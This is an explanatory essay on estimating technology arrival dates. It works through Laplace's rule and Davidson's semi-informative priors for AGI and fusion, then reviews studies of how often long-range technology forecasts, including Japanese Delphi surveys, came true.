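The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance that a breakthrough comes in the next year, given that it has not come yet. In the simplest case h never changes and the forecaster knows its value. Call the expected wait W. One year passes in any case, and with probability 1 − h the forecaster is then back at the start with the same expected wait ahead, so

W = 1 + (1 − h) × W, which gives W = 1 ÷ h

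This is why "ten years away" stayed a correct forecast in the made-up example of 100 technologies. With h at one in ten, the chance of success within any ten years was 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent.

Nobody knows h for a real technology, but a long run of failures is evidence that it is low. If fusion power had had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding every year since 1961, when the field was about ten years old, the chance that it would still not have succeeded by 2026 would be about one in a thousand. Anyone who started with an estimate of one in ten should have lowered it long ago.

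### If the yearly chance is unknown

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for this case while asking how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. He assumed that h is constant but unknown, and that before any evidence every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given h, the chance of n years without a breakthrough is (1 − h)^n. Averaging this over all values of h gives

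∫₀¹ (1 − h)^n dh = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of n + m years without a breakthrough is 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that m more failures follow the first n, which is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). The chance of success within those m years is therefore

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

This equals one half when m is n + 1, so the median further wait is about as long as the time that has already passed. The median is more useful than the average, which is infinite because h may be extremely close to zero. The chance of success in the next year alone is 1 ÷ (n + 2). *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, gives an easy way to remember this, which is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record and take the share of successes.

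In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Turchi (2022) describes almost exactly this pattern. He has worked on plasma physics and fusion for 60 years, and he recalls that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programs were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and so on. By 2022 he thought a commercial reactor could be more than 50 years off. He called fusion a problem "where the only time scale is the elapsed time". Laplace's rule gives median waits of 11, 21 and 31 years for a field aged 10, 20 or 30, so forecasters who knew only the field's age could reasonably have given roughly these dates. The long wait since then is not very surprising under the rule either, since it implies that about one in seven technologies still missing after 10 years will still be missing after 75.

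Turchi was remembering briefings, though, and published statements fit Laplace's rule less well. Under the rule, the forecast wait grows by a year each year, so the forecast date slips by two years per year. In the review by Takeda and colleagues, the date slipped almost that fast only in the 1990s, and by 2022 scientists expected a demonstration plant in about a quarter of the time the field had existed. They were either using other evidence or being too optimistic.

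According to the letter, people used to make the same joke, with the same 30 years, about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. Turchi, who works for a fusion start-up, thinks it helped that engineers could build and test new versions quickly, which gave them a measure of progress other than the passing of time. He fears that fusion experiments are too large and expensive to build and test as quickly. If he is right, a waiting-time rule suits fusion better than it suited electric rocket engines.

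### Why Laplace's rule starts too high

Davidson first tried Laplace's rule on AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), the report that supplied the list of 11 grand scientific goals. He counted from the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that founded the field. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, so the rule gave a chance of 16 ÷ 81, or about 20 percent, that AGI would arrive in the 16 years to 2036.

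He rejected this figure because the same rule gives the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Those early figures also depend on the length of a trial, because the rule always gives the first trial a 50 percent chance, however long it lasts. The ten-year chance is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials.

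A reader defended Laplace's rule in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*. The reader argued that the Dartmouth participants really were very optimistic, and that the unit of time stops mattering once a field is old. If AGI has not arrived by 2028, the rule gives it a 10.4 percent chance of arriving by 2036 counting in years and 10.2 percent counting in days. Davidson accepted the point about units but not the starting odds, since such a large advance has rarely or never come after so little effort. If the starting odds are too high, the later forecast will be too high as well, even after years of failure have lowered it.

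He also gave an example in which starting lower leads to a higher forecast. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20 percent chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise used Laplace's rule. Under that rule, 64 years of failure are so unlikely if AGI is possible that by 2020 they would be more than 90 percent sure it was impossible, and would put the chance of AGI by 2036 below 2 percent. If they had instead started with a 1 in 100 chance for the first year, they would be only 29 percent sure that AGI was impossible, and would put the chance by 2036 at 6.3 percent.

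### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson replaced Laplace's fixed starting point with four inputs that the forecaster chooses. He called the result a *semi-informative prior*, meaning a starting estimate based on general knowledge about research but not on the technology's actual progress.

The *first-trial probability*, p, is the chance of success in the first year of serious effort, as judged before any failures. Laplace's rule sets it at one half.

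The number of *virtual successes*, v, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is

1 ÷ (1/p + n/v)

If p is 1/100, a hundred years of failure lower the yearly chance to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. A high number of virtual successes suits a forecaster who has many similar projects to learn from and is confident about p. With an unlimited number, failures don't change the estimate, so the hazard rate is constant again. Davidson prefers between half a virtual success and one, because a century of failure at a yearly chance of 1/100 should lower the estimate noticeably but not bring it close to zero.

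With one virtual success, the same steps as before give the chance of success within m years after n failures:

m ÷ (1/p − 1 + n + m)

The median further wait is 1/p − 1 + n. Setting p to one half gives Laplace's rule again.

The other two inputs are the start date and the definition of a trial. For now, a trial is one calendar year. Turchi dates fusion research from the 1950s, so counting from 1951 gives 75 failed years by 2026. Counting AGI research from 1956 gives 70. With p = 1/100, the chance of fusion power within ten years is 10 ÷ (99 + 75 + 10), or 5 percent.

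| First-trial probability | Fusion power by 2036 | AGI by 2036 | Median further wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 12% | 71 years |
| 1/50 | 7% | 8% | 119 years |
| 1/100 | 5% | 6% | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 3% | 3% | 369 years |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1,069 years |

The AGI column applies only if AGI has not arrived yet. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. Someone with a less demanding definition may think AGI has already arrived.

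The failures so far limit how optimistic a forecaster can be, because even a p close to 1 gives only a 12.5 percent chance of AGI by 2036. The failures do much less to justify a very low forecast. With p = 1/300, seventy years of failure reduce the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. This model therefore gives little weight to the common sceptical argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have been trying for so long. To get a chance of about 1 percent by 2036, a sceptic has to argue that AGI always looked likely to take many centuries.

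The start date changes the estimate only modestly, as long as it is fairly recent. With p = 1/100, Davidson got a probability of 8.9 percent for 2021 to 2036 using a start date of 1956, and 12 percent using 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable. A start date of 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols, gave 3.3 percent.

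Someone could also argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting from then gives a chance of only 0.22 percent. Davidson replied that far less technical progress happened in an ancient year than in a modern one, so ancient years should count for less. When he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance rose to between 4 and 5 percent.

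### Bounding the first-trial probability

Davidson chose p by looking at the comparison technologies. For each of the four classes he used for AGI, he asked which values of p would give a reasonable chance of success over some period, such as the first 100 years of effort.

| Reference class | What it suggests for p | Reasoning | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Such fields often succeed, so AGI should get at least a 3% chance in its first century; the two estimates give 25% in 100 years and 50% in 50 years | Most |
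| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | If fields are pursuing ten of these, a high p for each would predict more breakthroughs than anyone expects | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | History has perhaps two examples, and AGI in particular is less likely than any such change | Somewhat |
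| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Mathematicians solve an open conjecture with about this chance each year | Least |

He has the least trust in the class with the best data, because solving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI. The most relevant class is based on the list of 11 successes, whose median is 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies p = 1/76, because the median wait at the outset is 1/p − 1. His cautious estimate is about four times lower, partly because the list leaves out failed projects.

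Davidson combined the classes by judgement rather than by formula. He settled on a range for p of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. Epoch AI mistakenly gives his best guess for p as 4 percent, which is the chance of AGI by 2036 that results from a p of 1/300. A p of 4 percent would have given a chance of about 15 percent by 2036.

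A forecaster can check an estimate of this kind by adding up the estimates for a class of comparable technologies. Suppose the forecaster gives each of ten technologies a 12 percent chance of arriving in the next decade. The forecaster should then expect an average of 1.2 major breakthroughs from that list in that decade. If that seems like too many, the individual estimates are too high.

### Counting effort instead of years

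A calendar year is a poor choice of trial if a field does far more work in some years than in others. Davidson therefore tried a second definition, in which a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total years that researchers have spent on AI. He used percentages because one more researcher-year matters less once a field has done a million of them. If each researcher-year counted as a separate trial, then after a thousand years of growing effort and constant failure, the chance of success in the next year would not have fallen.

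With this definition, a field that grows at a constant rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more. American research as a whole grew by about 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2014, while the number of AI papers had recently been growing by about 11 percent a year. One year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 years of research growing at the overall American rate.

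On this basis, the 70 years before 2026 count as 175 trials and the next ten years as 25. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 25 ÷ (299 + 175 + 25), or 5 percent, compared with 3 percent in calendar years. With p = 1/100, it rises from 6 to 8 percent. The probability rises by less than a factor of 2.5 because faster growth adds past failures as well as future attempts. The increase also depends on continued growth, since each year would contain fewer and fewer trials if the number of researchers levelled off.

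Under the third definition, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. To use it, Davidson had to convert computing power into an equivalent amount of research. An OpenAI study found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. The computing needed halved about five and a half times while total researcher-years roughly doubled once. He therefore treated five doublings of computing power as equal to one doubling of research.

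He then had to forecast spending. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest training run as of September 2020, had cost about $4.6 million. He assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold by 2036 and that the largest run would by then cost either $100 million or $100 billion. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7 percent at the lower spending level and 13 percent at the higher one. He got higher probabilities from guesses about how much computation AGI would need, based on the human brain and on evolution. Averaging all the results brought his central estimate to 15 percent. The inputs date from 2020 and would need updating before anyone used this version today.

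The published results for AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020, were:

| Definition of a trial | Low p | Central p | High p | High p and a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Defining a trial by effort changes the estimate about as much as tripling p. The highest probabilities come from combining a high p with a late start, because a late start excludes most of the failures that would otherwise lower the estimate.

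To combine the versions, Davidson gave each a starting weight and adjusted it according to how probable that version had made the failures so far. Suppose two versions start with equal weight, and one puts the chance of AGI by 2020 at 80 percent while the other puts it at 1 percent. When 2020 passes without AGI, the first version should keep only about 17 percent of the total weight. In his central case, Davidson gave each definition a starting weight of 30 percent and left 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible.

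His overall estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1 to 18 percent) and a 20 percent chance by 2100 (range 5 to 35 percent). He also calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6 percent. That year has passed, so the lower figure now applies.

### Objections to the model

Developing a technology is not a series of yearly random draws. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the method useless, arguing that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial", so it makes no sense to give such a trial a probability, let alone tie that probability to all later trials.

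Davidson accepts that the trials are unrealistic, but uses them to draw a curve for the total time a project will take. Choosing p = 1/300 gives AGI a 25 percent chance of success in its first century of effort, and people can debate that figure without believing in yearly draws. He also adjusts p to the length of the trial, so that counting in months gives the same answer as counting in years. This is a good reply to the complaint about units. But the curve still makes the first year the most likely single year for success, which is odd because a project as large as AGI could hardly have succeeded in 1957.

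To see how much this matters, he built versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes success almost impossible in the early years and more likely later. When he kept the chance for the first century at 25 percent, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and to 6.9 percent with a hundred. The estimate rises because the probability that would have fallen in the 1950s and 1960s moves to later decades.

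These versions assume nothing about how many achievements are still missing. A sceptic who does assume a number can make a much stronger case. If AGI needs three more breakthroughs, each with a 20 percent chance by 2036 under Laplace's rule, and they are independent, the chance of all three is only 0.8 percent, however many others researchers have already made. But independence is a strong assumption, as Davidson points out, because it means quick success on earlier problems is no evidence that the remaining ones are easy. A single advance might also solve two of them. The disagreement is then about how AI works, which the model was designed to leave out.

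A second objection is that p is a guess. Davidson calls all his arguments for it fairly weak, and he told a commenter that knowing about the failures up to 2020 may have pushed his range too low. The guess matters less for the next decade than for the long run. Between p = 1/1,000 and p = 1/100, the chance of AGI within ten years, counting by calendar years, varies from about 1 to 6 percent, so on this evidence alone AGI by 2036 is unlikely at any value in his range. The median wait varies from 169 to more than 1,000 years, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

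Critics could also say that the formula would give any long-held ambition, such as turning lead into gold, a decent chance of success. Davidson replies that the inputs for alchemy would be different. It has a much earlier start date, few people work on it now, and a forecaster would give more weight to its being impossible. This answers the objection, but only because the forecaster's own judgement about alchemy goes into the inputs.

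The model's most serious weakness is that it ignores all evidence of how close a technology is. Davidson asks readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard once a year how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI had arrived. That person would not know whether the latest systems could play chess, write software or do neither. Davidson left this evidence out deliberately to see what the other evidence supports on its own, and he agrees that for some people the omitted evidence is the most important.

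Counting years can give a badly wrong estimate, as it does for fusion. Someone who counted from 1951 would give a tokamak at most a 12 percent chance of passing a Q of 1 by 2036, although CFS has already built most of its SPARC tokamak. It would be better to estimate whether SPARC will work, and the number of years since 1951 is hardly relevant to that.

Davidson advises against using the method in such cases, and also when people can measure the rate of progress toward a goal, as with the number of transistors on a chip. The method also cannot represent a deadline. If a forecaster is 90 percent sure of success by some point, the formula puts far too much of the probability near the start.

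### Using the result as a starting point

Even when strong direct evidence exists, the waiting-time estimate is useful as a starting point to update. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. With p = 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10 in 179, or odds of 10 to 169. Suppose a forecaster then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI comes by 2036 as if it does not. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 100 to 169, or a 37 percent chance.

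| First-trial probability | Before direct evidence | After evidence with a factor of 10 | After evidence with a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 58% | 93% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 37% | 86% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 21% | 73% |

The factors in the table are made up, but they show that the choice of comparison technologies matters less as the evidence gets stronger. With moderate evidence, a forecaster who starts from 1/300 and one who starts from Laplace's rule still reach very different probabilities. A forecaster who has already counted trials by computing power can't also treat growth in computing power as new evidence, because that would use the same fact twice.

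Published forecasts give a rough idea of how much weight people have put on direct evidence. In a later comparison, Epoch AI rated Davidson's model the best of those based on general history, though its staff put more trust in a detailed model of the computing power that AGI would need. Davidson's model gives an 11 percent chance of AGI by 2050, while forecasts people made by judgement, using whatever they knew, averaged 57 percent. Moving from 11 to 57 percent takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 11. This figure is only an illustration, because the forecasters used different definitions of AGI and few of them probably started from Davidson's estimate.

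The same arithmetic can test someone else's forecast. A person who gives AGI an even chance by 2036 needs direct evidence that multiplies the odds by about 7 if they start from Laplace's rule, about 17 from p = 1/100, and about 37 from p = 1/300.

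## Checking how often ten-year forecasts come true

When an expert or a company says that a technology is about ten years away, a forecaster has to decide how much that *ten-year claim* should change the estimate. Even one such claim is strong evidence that a breakthrough is near if these claims usually come true, but it is very weak evidence if people make them about every technology, near or far. Several research teams have checked old forecasts and found success rates from 14 percent to more than 75 percent. The rates vary largely because the teams defined success differently.

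### A count of forecasts made ten or more years ahead

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published Davidson's model, also funded a study of forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. They come from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as the United Nations, NASA and the research organization RAND. Analysts judged 761 of the forecasts clear enough to check and were able to check 435 against what happened.

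The analysts counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast made in 1990 therefore succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. It failed if the event came in 1995 or never came. If the forecasters had given a range of dates, the analysts used that range instead.

By this standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35 percent.

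| Group of forecasts | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 10 years | 16 | 47 | 34% |
| Horizon of 11 to 20 years | 42 | 128 | 33% |
| Horizon of more than 20 years | 94 | 260 | 36% |
| About technology | 47 | 128 | 37% |
| About energy | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| About the economy | 17 | 91 | 19% |
| From quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| From models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
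| From scenarios and games | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| From expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

The 34 percent rate for ten-year forecasts is the most useful figure here, but it comes from only 47 forecasts. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 22 to 48 percent. Those forecasts also cover every subject, not just technology.

The data probably also exclude statements that something was "ten years away." The analysts' rules treat that phrase as a negative forecast, a claim that the event will not happen before then, and Mullins reports that the data contain none. The 34 percent therefore describes forecasts that named a date, in documents that Open Philanthropy chose partly because their authors had put substantial effort into them. Loose remarks in press releases may well come true less often.

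### Comparing forecasts with guesses

Mullins compared these rates with a 21 percent success rate for a random guess. To calculate it, the analysts assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, which is the longest horizon they kept (36 years) plus the largest error they kept (23 years). A forecast with a horizon of t years has a target 1 + 0.6t years wide, so a guess hits it with probability

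(1 + 0.6t) ÷ 59

The average chance over all horizons from 1 to 36 years is 21 percent. For a ten-year horizon, the target is 7 years wide and the chance is 12 percent. The chance rises to 22 percent at twenty years and 32 percent at thirty.

Ten-year forecasts beat guessing by a wider margin than forecasts of more than twenty years did. They succeeded 34 percent of the time, almost three times the 12 percent rate for guesses of the same length. Forecasts of more than twenty years succeeded 36 percent of the time, while guesses would have succeeded about 31 percent of the time. Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another because the three success rates are so close, but a much wider range of dates counted as correct for the longer forecasts.

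Mullins also concluded that all seven forecasting methods in the study were better than guessing, but the tests do not show this. The analysts tested only whether each method's results were bad enough to reject the assumption that it was at least as good as guessing. None were, but passing this test does not show that a method was better than guessing. One method passed with a single success in eight forecasts. The results for trends and models are good enough to support the conclusion for those methods, but the results for expert opinion are not, because experts succeeded less often than guessing would have.

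Before the main tests, the analysts also removed 12 forecasts with very large errors, but this hardly changes the conclusion about experts. All 12 were failures, and three came from experts. That left the experts with 10 successes in 58, which is not significantly worse than the 21 percent expected from guessing. An appendix includes all the experts' forecasts but counts 9 successes in 61. Mullins puts the probability of a result this poor at 4 percent if the experts were only guessing, but the binomial formula gives about 15 percent for those numbers. Either way, there are too few expert forecasts to show whether experts did better or worse than guessing.

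### How far to trust the gap between trends and experts

In the table, trend forecasts came true about three times as often as expert forecasts. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it may have little to do with the method. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts come from a single RAND study of 1964, so their 16 percent success rate mostly reflects one document. The trend forecasts come from three documents, whose success rates vary too much to give one dependable rate for the method. NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 19 of 28 right (68 percent), a United Nations study of city growth got 17 of 40, and a United Nations study of agriculture got 2 of 10 (20 percent).

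The RAND experts also took on harder subjects, such as predicting "high-IQ machines" by 2000, while the trend forecasters were often extending a population curve. Still, Meng and colleagues also found that trends did better than experts at forecasting energy costs, so the result deserves some weight.

Mullins's figures on timing errors cover only events that have happened, because an error in years can't be calculated for the rest. The analysts found a date for 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the main tests, and for 236 of the 423 forecasts overall. Most of the others were about events that had not happened, so the figures leave out the most optimistic forecasts. Readers can therefore easily misread the figures, which suggest that forecasters were as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, and that the events experts predicted happened about six years earlier than forecast, on average.

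Open Philanthropy found further problems once it had the results. Its analysts had read every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which produced some strange scores. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985, but the analysts marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in work at 55.2 percent in 1990. The real figure was 58.5 percent, but the analysts failed the forecast because the share had passed 55 percent in 1985, slightly too early.

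Other mistakes went in the forecasters' favor. Mullins states that the data contain no negative forecasts, but Open Philanthropy found one, a prediction that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. The analysts gave many forecasts of this sort a timing error of zero, although the forecasts made no claim about timing. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study and suggests that the study's list of forecasts may be more useful to someone who scores them differently.

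### Counts of technology forecasts alone

An earlier study that Mullins worked on, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), covered only technology. It used the same 30 percent rule but included short horizons. About 38 or 39 percent of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14 percent at longer ones. The figure for shorter horizons is close to Mullins's 34 percent for ten-year forecasts, which makes both a little more credible.

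The two studies disagree about longer horizons, where Mullins found success rates of 33 to 36 percent. The choice of documents might explain the disagreement, but the presence of population forecasts cannot, since Mullins's technology forecasts did slightly better than average. Because of this disagreement, forecasters have less reason to trust a success rate for twenty-year claims than one for ten-year claims.

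Fye and colleagues also found that, ignoring the date, experts' forecasts came true more often than any others, while quantitative methods were best at predicting the date. This suggests that experts may know which technologies are coming even when they cannot say in which decade, an ability the 16 percent figure does not measure.

A forecast's accuracy seems to depend as much on the field as on the method. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel rate each one, and the panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50 percent in every other field. Albright attributes this to long-running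 trends of falling cost and rising capability in computing and communications, which forecasters could already see in 1967. Cheaper computing also made further innovation cheaper, which kept the trends going.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the scoring in more detail. Eight judges rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed. Business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, particularly vague ones such as new techniques for keeping fit.

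Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected at least 90 of the innovations to arrive by 2000, in which case they were far too confident. The wording leaves some doubt, but their shorter list of "less likely" possibilities supports this reading, because they were willing to give some of those possibilities odds as good as five to one.

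These studies overlap. Mullins also used Kahn and Wiener's book and scored 12 of its 32 checkable forecasts (38 percent) as successes, not far from Albright's 45 percent. Because both studies assessed the same forecasters, Mullins's result is not independent evidence about forecasting.

Older forecasts had a similar record. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what had happened by the 1970s, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Expertise in the technology made no difference to accuracy. Predictions about a technology's effects on society were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

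### A high score for military forecasts

The most encouraging result comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 forecasts made between 1991 and 2000 about what armies would have by about 2020. The forecasts came from five groups of sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average rating was 0.76.

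Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The difference matches Albright's result for computing, although Kott and Perconti say the reasons are far from obvious.

Kott and Perconti's standard for success was much easier to meet than the 30 percent rule. A technology counted if someone in any advanced country had tested a complete prototype, offered it for sale or used it experimentally by 2020. It did not matter how early it had arrived or whether any army had adopted it. Judges gave partial credit to about one forecast in eight. Kott and Perconti also removed cautious phrases such as "if sufficient progress is made", which probably lowered the forecasters' scores.

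Some of the 81 forecasts contradict one another. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one, so a list containing both was bound to include a success and a failure. The scientists who judged the forecasts all worked for the Army and could use only published information. Kott and Perconti consider it a more serious gap that they did not try to count the technologies that arrived without any of the forecasters predicting them.

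They defend the easier standard by arguing that whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics and wars, which a technology forecaster should not have to predict. This is reasonable for planning research, but their 0.76 applies to working prototypes. Forecasts of when a technology will be in common use probably come true less often.

Kott and Perconti also describe TechCast, a project that predicts when technologies will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialized countries. Its ten-year forecasts reportedly varied by an average of three years in one direction and one in the other. If so, a typical TechCast forecast would pass Mullins's test, which is hard to reconcile with the 34 percent figure. But TechCast checked its own forecasts, apparently relying on expert opinion about whether a technology had reached 30 percent adoption.

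### Fifty years of Japanese surveys

Japan has the longest continuous record of expert forecasts. Since 1971 it has run a national survey about every five years, asking experts when they expect hundreds of specific developments, or "topics", to happen over the next thirty years. These are *Delphi surveys*, in which experts answer, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. The predicted year for each topic is the median answer from the second round. The first survey had 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149.

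At the end of 2009, panels of experts judged that about 70 percent of the topics in the first five surveys had come true, at least in part (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). A topic counted as coming true in part if some of what it described existed, or if it had come true from some points of view but not others.

The panels did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say exactly when a topic had come true. The 70 percent figure therefore does not measure whether the experts got the dates right.

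It also combines complete and partial successes. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, by the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, reports the two separately, as they stood about twenty years after each survey.

| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
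| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Only a tenth of the fifth survey's topics had come completely true after nearly two decades. The questions had changed since the first survey, so this low share doesn't necessarily mean that Japanese experts became worse at forecasting. Later surveys had more topics about explaining how something works or about a technology coming into wide use. Wide use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so panels often called such topics partly realized. The surveys also dropped most of their easy questions, as topics that experts expected relatively soon fell from 24 percent of the first survey to less than 2 percent of the fifth.

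According to Yokoo, the share of fully realized topics grows over time as partial successes gradually become complete, but the share that is unrealized stays at about 30 percent. Topics still unrealized after twenty years tend to remain impossible for decades or become obsolete. If that holds elsewhere, a forecaster should be much more hopeful about a late technology that already works in part than about one that doesn't work at all.

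### Dates that slipped and dates that came early

Some topics moved into the future with every survey. Experts have repeatedly predicted a way to stop cancer from spreading to other parts of the body:

| Survey | What the experts were dating | Predicted year | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Techniques in practical use | 1993 | 16 years |
| 1982 | Development of effective measures | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 years |
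| 1987 | Development of effective measures | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 years |
| 1992 | Effective measures in practical use | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 years |
| 2009 | A drug that prevents the spread | 2023 | 14 years |
| 2009 | The drug in general clinical use | 2032 | 23 years |

Three of the surveys have two dates, one from specialists in medicine and one from specialists in life science. From 1977 to 2009, the earliest predicted date moved from 1993 to 2023, a slip of 30 years in 32. That is almost a year per year, faster than fusion's dates have slipped since the 1990s. The predicted date stayed about 15 years away, although the milestone changed somewhat between surveys.

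Forecasts for large solar cells made of amorphous silicon, a form of silicon without a regular crystal structure, slipped in a different way, because the target changed along with the date. In 1987 experts expected such cells to convert more than 20 percent of sunlight into electricity by 1998, and in 1992 they expected it by 2004. The 2009 survey gave 2019 for a cheap, large thin-film cell with the same efficiency, but no longer specified the material. That made the later forecast easier to satisfy, which a comparison of the dates alone would miss.

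Yokoo reports that 20 to 30 percent of the topics not yet due after twenty years had already come true, at least in part. The panels picked out 13 topics from the fifth survey that came true more than five years early, nine of them in life science or medicine. Experts had expected 46 life science topics to come true after 2010, but 29 of these were at least partly realized by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two long-range topics came true early.

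This is good evidence that experts in life science overestimated how long their harder problems would take, but the panels judged generously. They rated all 13 early topics as only partly realized. One was space tourism around the Earth, and another was artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought processes, which few people in 2009 would have said existed.

Cloning is a clearer case. Experts in the sixth survey expected scientists to be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. In February 1997, shortly after they answered, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. Yokoo blames the survey method, because reporting the median answer hides the few people who foresee a breakthrough, and showing everyone the group's view encourages them to move toward it. Delphi surveys are therefore poor at predicting sudden advances, although they may predict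 steady ones fairly well.

The reasons topics failed also differed by field. Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall, and in medicine it accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures. Cost was also a major obstacle in energy, transport and space. In communications, a rival technology often arrived first. In 1992, for example, experts expected almost every country to have joined ISDN, an international network of digital telephone lines, by 2004, but that never happened because another technology took its place. Such a forecast is wrong about the technology, though people may still have got what they wanted by other means.

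The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), a newer assessment, found that about 70 percent of 1,596 topics had been fully or partly realized, almost the same total as in the earlier assessment. The topics included 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that were only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that earlier judges had found unrealized. Researchers looked for press releases and news reports, asked a network of experts about the topics they could not settle that way, and had specialists review the results. Including the 147 topics previously found unrealized should have lowered the figure, so the newer topics probably did slightly better than 70 percent. Again, the figure does not show how many topics were fully realized or how many were realized on time.

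### Why 34 percent and 70 percent can both be right

Mullins's 34 percent is the share of events that happened close to the predicted date, while the Japanese 70 percent is the share of topics that had at least partly come true by the time of the assessment, whatever their predicted date. The same set of forecasts could easily produce both figures.

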